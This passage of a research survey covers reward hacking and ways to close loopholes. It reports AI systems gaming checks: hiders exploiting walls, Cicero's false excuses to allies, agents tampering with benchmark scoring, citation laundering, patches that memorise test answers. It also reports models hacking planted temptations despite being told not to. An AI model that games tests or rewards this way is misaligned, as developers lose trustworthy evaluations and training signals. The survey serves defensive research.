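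### Repairs that opened another loophole

The GPU projects describe their repairs but give little detail on what their models did in response. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, some of which describe what happened after the first repair.

In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the playing field had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it indefinitely. The researchers put walls around the field and added a penalty for agents that went outside. The hiders later found that they could push a ramp through the new walls by forcing it into a corner at the right angle. This removed the ramps that the seekers needed to climb over the hiders' defences. The penalty applied to agents that left the field but not to objects, so the hiders were not penalised for removing a ramp, much as Composer had not been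 penalised for a broken tool call.

Meta built Cicero to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and may betray them. Its developers tied its messages to its plans so that it would generally not lie about them, and added a filter to block messages that would harm its position. When Cicero planned to betray an ally, every honest message failed the filter, so it sent none. After a move that an ally disliked, it would often claim to have missed that player's message. The honesty rule covered statements about plans but not silence or excuses about the past. Unlike the hiders' trick, the silence required no learning, because it followed from combining the two rules.

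Dharna and colleagues conclude that retraining a model after each newly discovered exploit cannot reliably prevent unforeseen ones. Their cases show that repairs can fail, but not how often, because they chose the cases for being surprising. Estimating the failure rate requires controlled experiments that close one loophole after another. In at least one of their cases, a simple repair was enough. An agent playing *Pokémon Red* earned rewards for seeing new screens, and it stayed in the first town watching animated water and flowers. Its developer raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

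## Experiments that close each loophole and let the search continue

Repeated patching has converged when a determined search stops finding exploits and honest work still earns its reward. How long that takes depends on how often a patch leaves another exploit that the search can find. If half of all patches leave one, closing a loophole takes two patches on average. If 90 per cent do, it takes ten, and if every patch does, the process never ends.

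*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a system that attacks the checklists used to score answers, patches each checklist it beats and then attacks the patched version. The second attack found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases (84 per cent). If that rate held in every round, closing a loophole would take about six patches on average, and 18 per cent of cases would still yield another exploit after ten. The system also patched the second exploits, but all 540 cases it processed came from these two rounds, so the success rate of a third attack is unknown. After the repairs, the honest answer outscored the exploit on 33 per cent of tasks, up from 0.1 per cent.

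### A list of prohibitions that grows during training

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), Liu, Mou and colleagues patched loopholes while a model was still training. Their environment, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. The researchers built 32 of them from real regulations by removing amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 are invented institutions with planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell the invented ones in fictional worlds such as a magical academy.

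The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, receives the regulation, the points available for each outcome and the current list of patches, then writes a plan in ordinary prose. The prompt does not instruct the policy to find loopholes. A second language model, Gemini-3-flash, translates the plan into actions from a fixed list that the policy cannot see, works out the consequences and adds up the points. After each round, Gemini-3-flash writes a rule prohibiting each successful exploit, and these rules join the list of patches for the next round.

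The reward for a plan is

- 0 if it breaks any patch or is malformed
- 0.5 + q if it complies but does not beat the best score so far
- 1 + q if it complies and beats the best score so far

q is the plan's rank among the compliant plans in its group of six, scaled from 0 to 1. The patches therefore act as a veto, with a growing list of violations that trigger it. Every compliant plan receives a reward of at least 0.5, and a plan that violates a patch receives 0, however lucrative it is.

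Ten rounds of training produced 60 plans for each rule system. On the real regulations, those plans exploited 61.25 per cent of the loopholes that the removed amendments had closed. The table compares this rate with the rates for three searches that also had 60 plans but did not train the policy.

| Search | Real regulations | Invented | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 separate plans, no patches | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
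| Patches added to the prompt each round | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search, which recombines the best plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning with patches | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

The untrained model could already find most of these loopholes. Training added about eight percentage points on the real regulations, but it gave no advantage over the best alternative on the other two sets. Qwen3 may also have read about the real loopholes and their repairs before this training, so part of the rediscovery could be memory. Some evidence suggests that training taught a more general skill. A policy trained only on the real regulations later found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than policies trained directly on the invented and fictional systems.

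### Multiplying the penalties by twenty

The point systems in SocioHack include deductions for bad outcomes. In a social-media example, the deduction is 10 points for a removed post and 100 for a suspended account. Liu and colleagues multiplied these deductions by factors from 0 to 20 and left everything else unchanged, including the zero reward for breaking a patch. The share of historical loopholes that the policy found stayed roughly the same. Larger deductions mainly delayed the first successful exploit.

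This fits the break-even rule for penalties, because a larger deduction affects only the plans that risk triggering it. Suppose one plan gains 300 points but has a one-in-five chance of a suspension, while another gains 200 points with no such risk. With the normal deduction of 100 points, the first plan averages 280 and ranks higher. With twenty times that deduction, it averages −100, and training favours the second plan. If the second plan also exploits a loophole, the policy has only switched to an exploit that doesn't risk suspension. The sweep did not vary the penalty for breaking a patch, so it shows little about penalties of that kind.

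Restraining the policy made little difference either. On three of the regulations, a KL penalty left the average share of loopholes found between 0.67 and 0.73, compared with 0.70 without one. Sampling less varied plans reduced the share to 0.57.

### A hundred rounds of patches

Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds on five of the real regulations. In the table, rounds count from zero, and the last column gives the share of historical amendments whose loopholes the policy found.

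| Regulation | Loopholes counted | Round with best score | Plans passing in final round | Amendments matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 50 | 0% | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 17% | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 36 | 0% | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 0% | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 0% | 80% |

Most scores peaked early, but the number of loopholes kept rising through the hundredth round. The reward formula may be part of the reason, because q depends only on rank. The best of six poor plans gets the same q as the best of six valuable ones, so training keeps rewarding the best plan even after the remaining exploits have lost most of their value.

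The researchers' explanation is that many patches targeted the visible wording or the reported score and left the underlying mechanism in place. The drug-patent runs illustrate this. In the United States, the maker of a brand-name drug can sue the manufacturer of a cheaper generic version, which puts the generic's approval on hold for 30 months. The first patch stopped the company from stacking several such delays. Later patches restricted settlements that pay a rival to wait, then limited the extra protection a company could get from reformulating a drug and capped the number of lawsuits per drug. Each patch blocked one way of keeping generics off the market but left it profitable to do so by other means.

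American law has followed a similar path. Congress limited the delays in 2003, the Supreme Court opened the settlements to antitrust challenge in 2013, and bills against some of the later practices had not passed by 2026. The policy may have drawn on that history, which was public before its training.

Rewording also works because of how SocioHack scores plans. The patches apply to a plan's text, but the points depend on the actions the simulator infers from it. A plan that describes the same actions in more compliant language can therefore pass the patches and earn the same points. Changing the points awarded for those actions would close this loophole however the plan is worded.

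These runs do not establish that patching never converges, because in four of the five, no plan passed in the final round. The patches may by then have blocked every exploit the policy could produce, or they may have become so restrictive that honest plans failed too. Liu and colleagues did not report testing whether an honest plan could still pass, so the results fit either explanation.

### How far to trust the simulated rules

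A language model simulates the institutions in SocioHack and also decides whether a plan matches a historical loophole. Its matching decisions agreed with the human verdict on 93 of 100 pairs, although the two people who first labelled the pairs agreed with each other on only 83. Human labellers accepted the simulator's reading of a plan's actions 90 per cent of the time. These checks did not test whether the simulated consequences were realistic.

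The policy might also have been exploiting the simulator's quirks instead of the regulations. To check, the researchers showed the policy model pairs of plans and asked which would score higher. It was right 53.7 per cent of the time and strongly favoured whichever plan came first. They take this as evidence against exploitation of the simulator, but the evidence is weak because training can reinforce a habit that scores well even if the model cannot predict the scores when asked.

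The historical amendments cover only the loopholes that regulators noticed. In the long airline run, the policy produced 65 counted loopholes but matched only 70 per cent of the known amendments. The plans that matched no amendment could be new loopholes, variations on old ones or mistakes by the judge. In a different run on airline tickets, a single plan matched nine of the ten amendments, so one broad plan can account for most of a regulation's score.

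### Agent benchmarks that closed in three rounds

Agent benchmarks test models on practical tasks and score the results automatically. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, list its flaws and build a working exploit. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test. A second coding agent then patches the benchmark, and BenchJack attacks it again. Neither agent is trained during this process.

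BenchJack found exploits in all ten benchmarks it examined, and in nine of them it got near-perfect scores without solving a task. After one round of patching, almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack searched again, only four benchmarks were less than half as exploitable as before. Others, including SWE-bench Verified and the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, were still highly exploitable.

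The researchers ran three rounds of patching on the four benchmarks that had improved. The share of exploitable tasks fell below 10 per cent in all four, and reached zero in WebArena, which tests web browsing, and OSWorld, which tests desktop use. The selection favoured good results, because the researchers chose these four for responding well to the first patch. The published curves show only the share of exploitable tasks, which would reach zero even if a patch rejected every answer.

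Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how each benchmark was built. Patches held where the agent worked in a separate environment from the scoring program and submitted its output in a fixed format. They failed where the agent could change the environment where the scoring ran, because it could then interfere with any check the patch added. Fixing those benchmarks requires moving the scoring to a separate environment.

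### A regression test for every closed exploit

*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) simulates an online clothing shop that an agent runs for between 30 and 365 days. Profit makes up 70 per cent of the score, shipping orders and handling returns properly 20 per cent, and attendance 10 per cent. The researchers looked for exploits in 756 early trials and in the simulator's code. They closed each exploit they found and wrote a test that fails if it works again. They also added each exploit to a scripted policy called the exploiter, which replays all of them whenever the researchers recalibrate the benchmark.

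The catalogue has seven exploits and two bugs that had penalised honest play. The repairs mostly change what an action earns:

| Exploit | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting early | Attendance is a share of the periods played | Attendance is a share of the whole task |
| Cancelling orders at the end | Open orders disappear without a fine | Every order due by the end still counts |
| Giving partial refunds | Any refund above a minimum earns full credit | Credit rises with the amount refunded |

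An agent that quit after 5 of 60 periods got full marks under the old attendance rule but gets 8 per cent under the new one. It cannot get round a repair like this by rewording its plan to justify leaving.

After the repairs, the exploiter averaged 0.04, compared with 0.46 to 0.76 for three scripted strategies that traded honestly. Even a strategy that attended every period but did nothing scored 0.10. This shows that the known exploits no longer earn high scores, but the exploiter does not search for new ones. Calibration also requires the exploiter to score below every honest strategy before the benchmark is released, so its low score partly reflects that requirement.

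Some limited searches did look further. On one task with a pass mark of 0.72, 300 random attempts reached at most 0.21, and 300 attempts that each tried to improve on the best so far reached 0.40. Raghuvanshi and colleagues also trained a 27-billion-parameter model in the shop for 1,080 episodes. Its average score on new tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.37, mainly because it shipped more orders on time and handled more returns, and they report no new exploit. But the trained model still scored below the weakest honest trading strategy, so the run was not a demanding test. For most of the run, the training reward also differed from the official score, because the researchers lowered the minimum score for profit. The untrained model had almost always received the original minimum, so training could not easily distinguish small losses from large ones.

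### Hardening the environment once

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured how often 13 models took shortcuts in multi-step data and programming tasks without being told to cheat. Four changes to the environment together cut the rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the task success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent.

| Change | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
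| Randomise intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| Verify each step | 4.4% |
| Remove files the task does not need | 4.1% |
| Protect the grader and require strict formats | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

If each change had removed the same proportion of exploits with or without the others, the combined rate would have been about 1.3 per cent. The observed 0.8 per cent suggests that the changes reinforced one another, perhaps because a model often switches to another shortcut when one is closed.

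This was a single round of hardening, with no further training against the new environment. The rate of cheating also depends on how hard the tasks are. When Thaman made the tasks harder and left the available exploits unchanged, all 13 models cheated more often. The rate for OpenAI's o3, for example, rose from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent. Thaman expects further hardening to bring diminishing returns unless evaluations keep developing alongside the models.

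### Why patching closes some systems and not others

The four projects differ in what the agent can do, how the score works, how hard the search is and what the researchers count as fixed.

| | SocioHack | BenchJack | StoreBench | Reward Hacking Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions | Any plan in prose | Code, files, web or desktop | 29 shop tools | Code and files |
| Scoring | Language model | Mostly programs | Program with exact replay | Programs |
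| Search after patching | Policy in training | Coding agent seeking exploits | Mainly replay of known exploits | Models doing ordinary tasks |
| Evidence of a fix | Policy finds no new loophole | Auditor cannot build an exploit | Known exploits score below honest play | Models exploit less often |

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) applied the same patching method to KernelBench, a set of GPU tasks, and to Terminal-Bench. One model attacked the scoring program, another patched it, and a check confirmed that a legitimate solution still passed. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then attacked the patched programs without seeing their code. The patches cut its success rate from 76 per cent to zero on KernelBench, but only from 39 to 17 per cent on Terminal-Bench.

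All KernelBench tasks use one scoring procedure, so a good patch to it protects every task. Terminal-Bench tasks involve different files, programs and goals, and many need their own checks. This supports the view that patching is harder when the agent's possible actions are more open-ended. The argument that a finite evaluation always leaves something unmeasured applies to both benchmarks, so it cannot explain the difference.

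Deterministic scoring alone explains less of why patches work on some benchmarks and not others. It makes StoreBench's regression tests reliable, because the same actions always produce the same score. But Terminal-Bench also scores with programs and remained exploitable, while BenchJack's patches closed the loopholes in WebArena, which uses a language-model judge for some tasks. Whether the agent can tamper with the scoring appears to matter more. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) moved the scoring of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks into a separate environment before they patched anything. That step alone cut the success rate of blind attacks by Claude Opus 5 from 69.9 to 30.1 per cent, and repeated patching then lowered it to 12.1 per cent.

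Patches that appear to work can fail against a stronger search. When Opus 5 could read the scoring code, it still succeeded in 63.1 per cent of attacks on the same patched tasks, down from 99.3 per cent originally. The rate was still falling at the last measured round, so more patching might have lowered it further. Collecting up to 15 attacks and making one combined repair, with the same checks for honest solutions, left the rate at 83.3 per cent, which suggests that searching again after each patch helps.

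A weak search can also make patching seem complete before it is. In one of Zhong and colleagues' KernelBench runs, the attacking model could not read the scoring code or benefit from patches made for other tasks, and it stopped finding exploits after two rounds. Claude Opus 4.7 then succeeded in 61 per cent of its own attacks, the same rate as before the patches. In the full version, attacks by outside models failed from the eighth round onwards, but the attacker inside the loop was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds.

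Counting a task as fixed after a few failed attacks is risky too. Zeng and colleagues report that, after hardening, all three blind attack attempts failed on 201 of the 295 tasks that Opus 5 could initially exploit. An exploit that works 10 per cent of the time would fail in all three attempts 73 per cent of the time. During reinforcement learning, a policy may make thousands of attempts, and a single success can be enough to start reinforcing the exploit.

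A fix also has to let honest work through. After five rounds on KernelBench, the patches blocked all of Gemini's unguided attacks, but they also rejected every honest solution tested. The loop had checked the patches only against a reference solution that did not use the standard way of submitting GPU code. When the researchers relaxed the rules that caused the problem, 98 per cent of honest solutions passed again, but so did 61 per cent of the attacks. By the eighth round, the relaxed version blocked all the attacks and still accepted 98 per cent of honest solutions. On Terminal-Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76 to 65 per cent.

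For some tasks, no patch to the scoring program can close the loophole. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it. Inside the test environment, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so the scoring program cannot detect whether the agent overwrote the file or only deleted it.

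## Tests that look for loopholes in a reward rule

A reward function is a program, so a designer can run it on saved rollouts before using it to train a model. One useful test is to make a rollout worse in a single way and score it again. If the score does not fall, the rule has a loophole.

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *HERALD*, built such a test for agents that search a collection of passages and cite what they find. They used saved rollouts by Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on three benchmarks whose questions require several facts. The reward was

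R₀ = 1.15a + 1.05g + 0.30c − 0.04t − 0.80v − 0.55h − 0.004ℓ

Here, a is the quality of the answer, g is how well the citations support it, c is compliance with the output rules, t is the cost of searching, v is the number of invalid actions, ℓ is length, and h is the share of seven warning flags that the rollout triggers. The seven include flags for searching too little and for citing a passage the agent never retrieved.

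### Three edits to a finished rollout

The first edit deletes every search and its results but keeps the answer and citations. The second replaces a citation with an invented one. The third, citation laundering, replaces a citation with one to a real passage that the agent never retrieved. For this third edit, a small program lists up to eight candidate passages, ranked by word overlap with the question and the agent's answer. The program has no access to the correct answer or the benchmark's list of supporting passages.

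An edit succeeds if the edited rollout scores at least as high as the original, and the attack-success rate is the share of rollouts on which the edit succeeds. A reward for correct answers alone has an attack-success rate of 100%, because none of the edits changes the answer and the score therefore stays the same. The table gives the rates for four more elaborate rewards.

| Reward | Search deleted | Invented citation | Laundering, first candidate | Laundering, worst of eight |
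|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₀ | 0% | 0% | 4.30% | 6.66% |
| R₀ with a stronger check on unretrieved citations | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| R₀ with a stronger check for each edit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Full bundle of penalties | 0% | 0% | 1.69% | 3.37% |

The last column uses the candidate with the highest reward, which an attacker could not identify without the benchmark's answers. It is still relevant to training, because training tries many variations and reinforces those that get high reward. The rate also depends on the candidates. With a standard keyword-search ranking and sixteen candidates, the worst case under R₀ rose to 13.74 per cent.

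R₀ already penalised laundering, but only through one of the seven flags, which deducts 0.55 ÷ 7, or about 0.08. Swapping a citation can add far more than that through the support term, which has a weight of 1.05. The largest gain in the audit was 0.81. The stronger check deducts a further 1.2, so every laundered rollout scores below its original. A deduction of 0.3 still let 4.0 per cent through, and one of 0.6 let through 3.2 per cent.

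### How an added penalty can weaken a reward

The full bundle contains the same 1.2 deduction and several others, yet some laundering succeeds again. The cause is a 0.8 deduction for citing a passage outside the benchmark's list of supporting evidence. In one saved pair, the original rollout cited a retrieved passage that was not on the list, and the edit removed that fault but introduced a worse one.

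| Reward | Edited score minus original score |
|---|---|
| R₀ | +0.81 |
| After adding 1.2 for unretrieved citations | −0.39 |
| After also adding 0.8 for unlisted citations | +0.41 |

In general, let M be the edited score minus the original score, and add a penalty of size λ with a detector f that returns 0 or 1. The new difference is

M′ = M − λ × [f(edited) − f(original)]

If the detector flags only the edited rollout, M falls by λ. If it flags both or neither, M does not change. If it flags only the original, M rises by λ, because the deduction applies only to the original. An attack that an earlier rule had defeated succeeds again when this increase is at least as large as the margin by which it had failed.

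If every added detector that flags an original also flags its edited version, then adding detectors can only make a set of penalties stronger. Detectors that raise false alarms break this condition. The full bundle applied its targeted penalties to 26 per cent of rule-abiding rollouts, mainly because it treated the benchmark's list as complete. Worst-case laundering succeeded 13.92 per cent of the time on originals that had incurred the 0.8 deduction, and 0.22 per cent of the time on the rest.

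Average scores hide the problem. Laundering lowered the reward by an average of 2.13 under the full bundle and 1.69 under the single stronger check, but attacks succeeded only under the bundle. Deducting more than 1.61 for unretrieved citations would restore the right order in the saved pair, but dropping the unreliable penalty is simpler.

### How much zero successes can prove

The single stronger check let no attack through on 593 questions. If the true success rate were p and the questions were independent, the chance of seeing no success in n questions would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5 per cent:

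p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 593, this gives an upper bound of 0.50 per cent. The bound would be 9.5 per cent after 30 clean trials, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. An exploit with a rate of 0.5 per cent would be rare in an audit but would occur about 290 times in a training run with 58,000 rollouts.

The bound requires independent trials. One benchmark's questions appear twice in the data, so Liu and colleagues count questions instead of rollouts. The bound covers only edits of the kind they tried, on questions like those they used. It does not cover citations that the agent retrieved but that do not support the answer, which the check cannot detect.

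### Training on the repaired reward

Liu and colleagues then trained two policies from the same checkpoint, with the same random seed, questions and budget of about five million generated tokens. The only difference was that one policy's reward included the extra 1.2 deduction. They required that the repair lower exact match by no more than two points on any benchmark, judged by the lower end of the 95 per cent interval.

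| Benchmark | Change in exact match | 95% interval | Target met |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | +3.5 | 0.4 to 6.6 | Yes |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | +1.6 | −1.95 to 5.1 | Yes, narrowly |
| MuSiQue | −0.8 | −3.5 to 2.0 | No |

Averaged over the three, the share of correct citations rose by 2.0 points and unsupported citations fell by 1.7 points. When the researchers laundered citations in the new policies' rollouts and scored the results with R₀, the attack succeeded less often on two benchmarks.

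The repair may not have caused these differences. Only 18 of the 58,368 training rollouts triggered the check, in seven of about 7,300 groups, and the penalty changed the advantages in only five of those seven. Each reward also had only one training run, and the intervals cover variation between questions but not between runs, so chance variation between the two runs could produce the same differences. Laundering did not become rarer either. In the final evaluation, it appeared in none of 3,840 rollouts by the policy trained on R₀ and in seven by the policy trained on the repaired reward, too few to show a difference either way.

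In the other two groups, group-relative scoring cancelled the penalty. Liu and colleagues point out that if every rollout in a group triggers a check, subtracting the group mean removes the penalty. That can explain at most one of the two cases, since two full groups of eight would take 16 of the 18 rollouts and leave only two for the other five groups. Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel a penalty, because it discards the size of reward differences.

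### Predicting which loophole training will find

Training has little chance to reinforce a loophole that the policy almost never uses. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) use this to forecast which loopholes a policy will learn to exploit. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems, with another language model judging its answers. Such judges sometimes mark worthless text as correct. One accepted a lone opening brace on 63 per cent of problems and the words "Thought process:" on 61 per cent.

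For each of 14 patterns like these, they calculated what they call exposure:

exposure = responses per step × share showing the pattern × share the judge accepts

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 0.3 per cent of responses and that the judge accepts 90 per cent of the time earns reward about 0.7 times per step. A pattern that appears in 4 per cent of responses earns reward about six times per step, even if the judge accepts it only 60 per cent of the time, so training should exploit the second pattern first.

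The untrained model produced the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, too rarely to test the forecast. The researchers therefore added the patterns to a short round of fine-tuning in different proportions, then ran reinforcement learning against seven judges. The model came to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to be exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest acceptance rate in six and the highest starting frequency in two. Six further runs each used two added patterns that exposure and one of the simpler measures ranked in opposite orders, and the exposure ranking was correct in all six.

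Forecasts were less reliable after a simulated patch. Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern by rule in each of four runs, and exposure correctly predicted which pattern would take over next in three. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30 per cent of the time, hardly more than the 26 per cent for the policy's responses in general. Exposure also does not predict what follows the first exploit. In several runs a second pattern with a higher acceptance rate later displaced the first. All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where an accepted trick is often the only success in its group.

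The forecast covers only patterns already on the list, in one small model trained for 300 steps, but it helps to explain the result for citations. The 18 laundered rollouts came from 912 training steps, or about 0.02 per step. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited. The citation figure is nearly a hundred times lower than that, although the two settings are too different to share a threshold.

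*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts when a known exploit will take over, defined as the first step at which half of all rollouts use it. Its simulator represents each training problem by three probabilities: that the model solves it, hacks it or does something else. The simulator estimates from real runs how reinforcing one outcome on one problem shifts these probabilities on all the others. It can then simulate a training plan that nobody has run.

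After learning from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the simulator predicted the takeover step for eight unseen plans with a four-billion-parameter model. Its median error was 11.3 per cent. Estimates from five real runs of each plan had an error of 23.5 per cent, because runs of the same plan vary so much. The simulator's ranking of the plans had a correlation of 0.85 with the true ranking.

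How often a model hacked before training did not determine how soon hacking took over, since some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach that point. Hacking took over sooner when easy problems came first or when more attempts were sampled per problem. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four problem orders, which delayed the takeover by 96.6 per cent on average compared with four ordinary orders. The delay is useful if training stops in time, but the loophole remains. The method also needs earlier runs on the same problems in which a detector has already recognised the hack.

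### Feeding wrong answers to the checker

Both forecasts start from a list of known flaws. Software engineers find flaws by fuzzing, which means generating many odd inputs and seeing which ones are wrongly accepted. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to programs that check answers. The method scores each generated answer with both the checker under test and a stricter one, and examines every answer that only the checker under test accepts.

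Ray wrote deliberately weak checkers for arithmetic, tool calls and short programs. They accepted 83, 87 and 56 per cent of wrong answers respectively. Adding checks one at a time shows which ones matter, here for 500 wrong tool calls:

| Check added | Wrong calls still accepted |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 437 |
| Tool name is correct | 374 |
| Values are correct | 187 |
| No extra fields | 124 |
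| No duplicate fields | 62 |
| No text around the call | 0 |

The final result of zero is weak evidence because the same author planted the bugs, generated the wrong answers and wrote the strict checker. Ray acknowledges that this result covers only the generated cases.

Among the existing tools tested, the open-source mathematics checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong. All ten responses contained the correct number but never marked it as the final answer. A stricter tool accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of 100 responses, compared with 90 for math-verify. A third tool rejected all 80 wrong tool calls only because it could not read any of them. A report of zero errors therefore needs to include the number of inputs the checker evaluated.

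Group-relative training compares answers with one another, so it matters whether a checker ranks answers correctly as well as whether it accepts wrong ones. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measure how often a checker ranks a worse answer above a better one, counting a tie as half an error. They needed a task with an exact true score, so they used access-control rules that allow or block an action according to ten features, such as the user's role. The model has to name the features behind each decision. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out exactly which features are responsible.

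The researchers measured each checker's ranking errors before training a four-billion-parameter model against it. The model's true score started at 0.73. Where two final scores are given, each comes from a separate run.

| Checker | Ranking error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Looks only at the decision | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Asks whether the named features are enough | 0.21 | 0.67, 0.64 |
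| Exact, but misreads 5% of features | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| Exact, but misreads 30% of features | 0.31 | 0.64 |

The third checker gives too much reward because naming every feature always counts as "enough". The model learned to pad its answers, in one case naming eight features when only three determined the decision, while the checker's average score on held-out questions reached 0.94. The checker that scored only the decision gave full marks to nearly every answer, so the model learned nothing on 137 of 150 steps.

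Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that designers can predict the kind of failure from a checker's ranking error, whether it scores too high or too low, and a short pilot run. They advise erring towards scores that are too low. Their results support this advice only when damage is measured per unit of ranking error, since the checker with 30 per cent random misreadings did as much damage as the one that rewarded padding. The size of the damage was also unpredictable. In ten runs with different software and models, the loss from the padding checker was between 0.02 and 0.10 points, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs. The measurement is therefore better for comparing checkers than for estimating a loss.

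### Auditing coding tasks

In coding, the checker is a suite of tests, and a known correct fix usually exists for comparison. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a language model to write patches that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the reference fix on 6 to 12 further inputs. A task counted as hackable if any passing patch behaved differently from the reference fix.

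| Attacking model | Hackable tasks | Difference appears on an input from the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The middle column may include legitimate alternative fixes, so the last column is the safer estimate. Both rates depend on the attacker as much as on the tests. Comparing patches with the reference fix is essential, because when the attacker could not see that fix, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" were that same fix.

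Repairs to loopholes also need to be checked. Language models wrote new tests to block the exploits, but the reference fix failed 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, so those tests would have penalised correct work. When a judge model claimed that a test blocked an exploit, it was wrong in 30 of the 61 cases that could be checked by running the code. In one configuration, the judge reported that seven of eight hackable tasks had been repaired, but running the code confirmed only one repair. Repeated patching and retesting with such a judge could therefore appear to succeed while leaving most loopholes open.

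Weak tests have let bad examples into training data. Rajan checked 873 rollouts from an open coding agent's training data, all of which had passed their tests. In 19.4 per cent, the code behaved differently from the reference on an input that the bug report described. A language model reviewed these cases and judged 6.9 per cent of the 873 to be wrong fixes, while other model reviews gave figures between 6.4 and 10.5 per cent. One patch recognised the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a stored table. No person reviewed the models' verdicts.

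Rajan also looked for loose tests without using an attacker. He took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks, corrupted them by scaling, shuffling or blanking values, and ran each task's grader on the results. Five graders accepted output that was clearly wrong, including one that gave full marks after "not a number" had replaced the locations it was supposed to check. An agent told to look for weaknesses had scored zero on all 61 tasks it finished, including four of the five tasks with these graders. By the formula for zero successes, a score of zero on 61 tasks is still consistent with a success rate of up to 4.8 per cent.

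### Checks while training runs

A policy can develop habits that no saved rollout contains, so the tests have to continue on fresh ones. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, rewrite a response in two ways. One set of rewrites changes only the layout, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers. The other changes the content and keeps the layout. If F is the average fall in the judge's score after layout changes and C the fall after content changes, the test flags responses with a high value of

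G = F ÷ (F + C)

In the paper's example of a good summary, F is 0.08 and C is 0.15, so G is 0.35, below the threshold of 0.6. In its example of gaming, F is 0.31 and C is −0.12, because changing the content raised the score. G is then 1.63, although the paper describes it as lying between 0 and 1. The test still flags this response. But if F were 0.10 and C were still −0.12, G would be −5, and the test would miss a response whose score depended on layout alone.

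The complete system adds two other detectors, one of which tracks how closely the judge's scores agree with human ratings. On 1,200 human-labelled responses, 74.2 per cent of those it flagged were gaming the judge (precision), and it flagged 78.6 per cent of those that were gaming (recall). About 17 per cent of the responses were gaming, so these rates imply roughly 160 correct flags, 55 false alarms and 45 misses. The rates may be slightly too high, because they match the paper's best single combination of task and judge, and a separate comparison gives the full system 71.7 per cent precision and 75.2 per cent recall. Each run had ten checkpoints, and the system's warnings came a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality.

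The layout test cannot detect exploits that survive reformatting. On its own, it caught 18 per cent of responses with invented citations and 12 per cent of those that flattered the user by agreeing. Tracking agreement with human ratings caught 71 and 67 per cent, respectively. For citations, an exact check like the one in *HERALD* is a better choice.

Reasoning tasks allow a similar test. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* describes models that had to find a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", but instead listed the answer for each train. A checker that looks only at the given examples accepts either the rule or the list. The remedy is to check the same output again on a logically equivalent version of the task, where a general rule should still work but a memorised list should not.

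Another approach is to plant a loophole and watch for its use. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added a simulated file system to 21 text games, with temptations such as a file containing the solution, or source code with a usable bug. A program records when a model takes one, so no judge has to interpret the behaviour. Across 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average hack rate was 17.2 per cent. The rate usually rose with the difficulty of the game, and telling models not to hack reduced it but did not eliminate it. Once a model had hacked in one game, it nearly always hacked again in later games played with the same memory.

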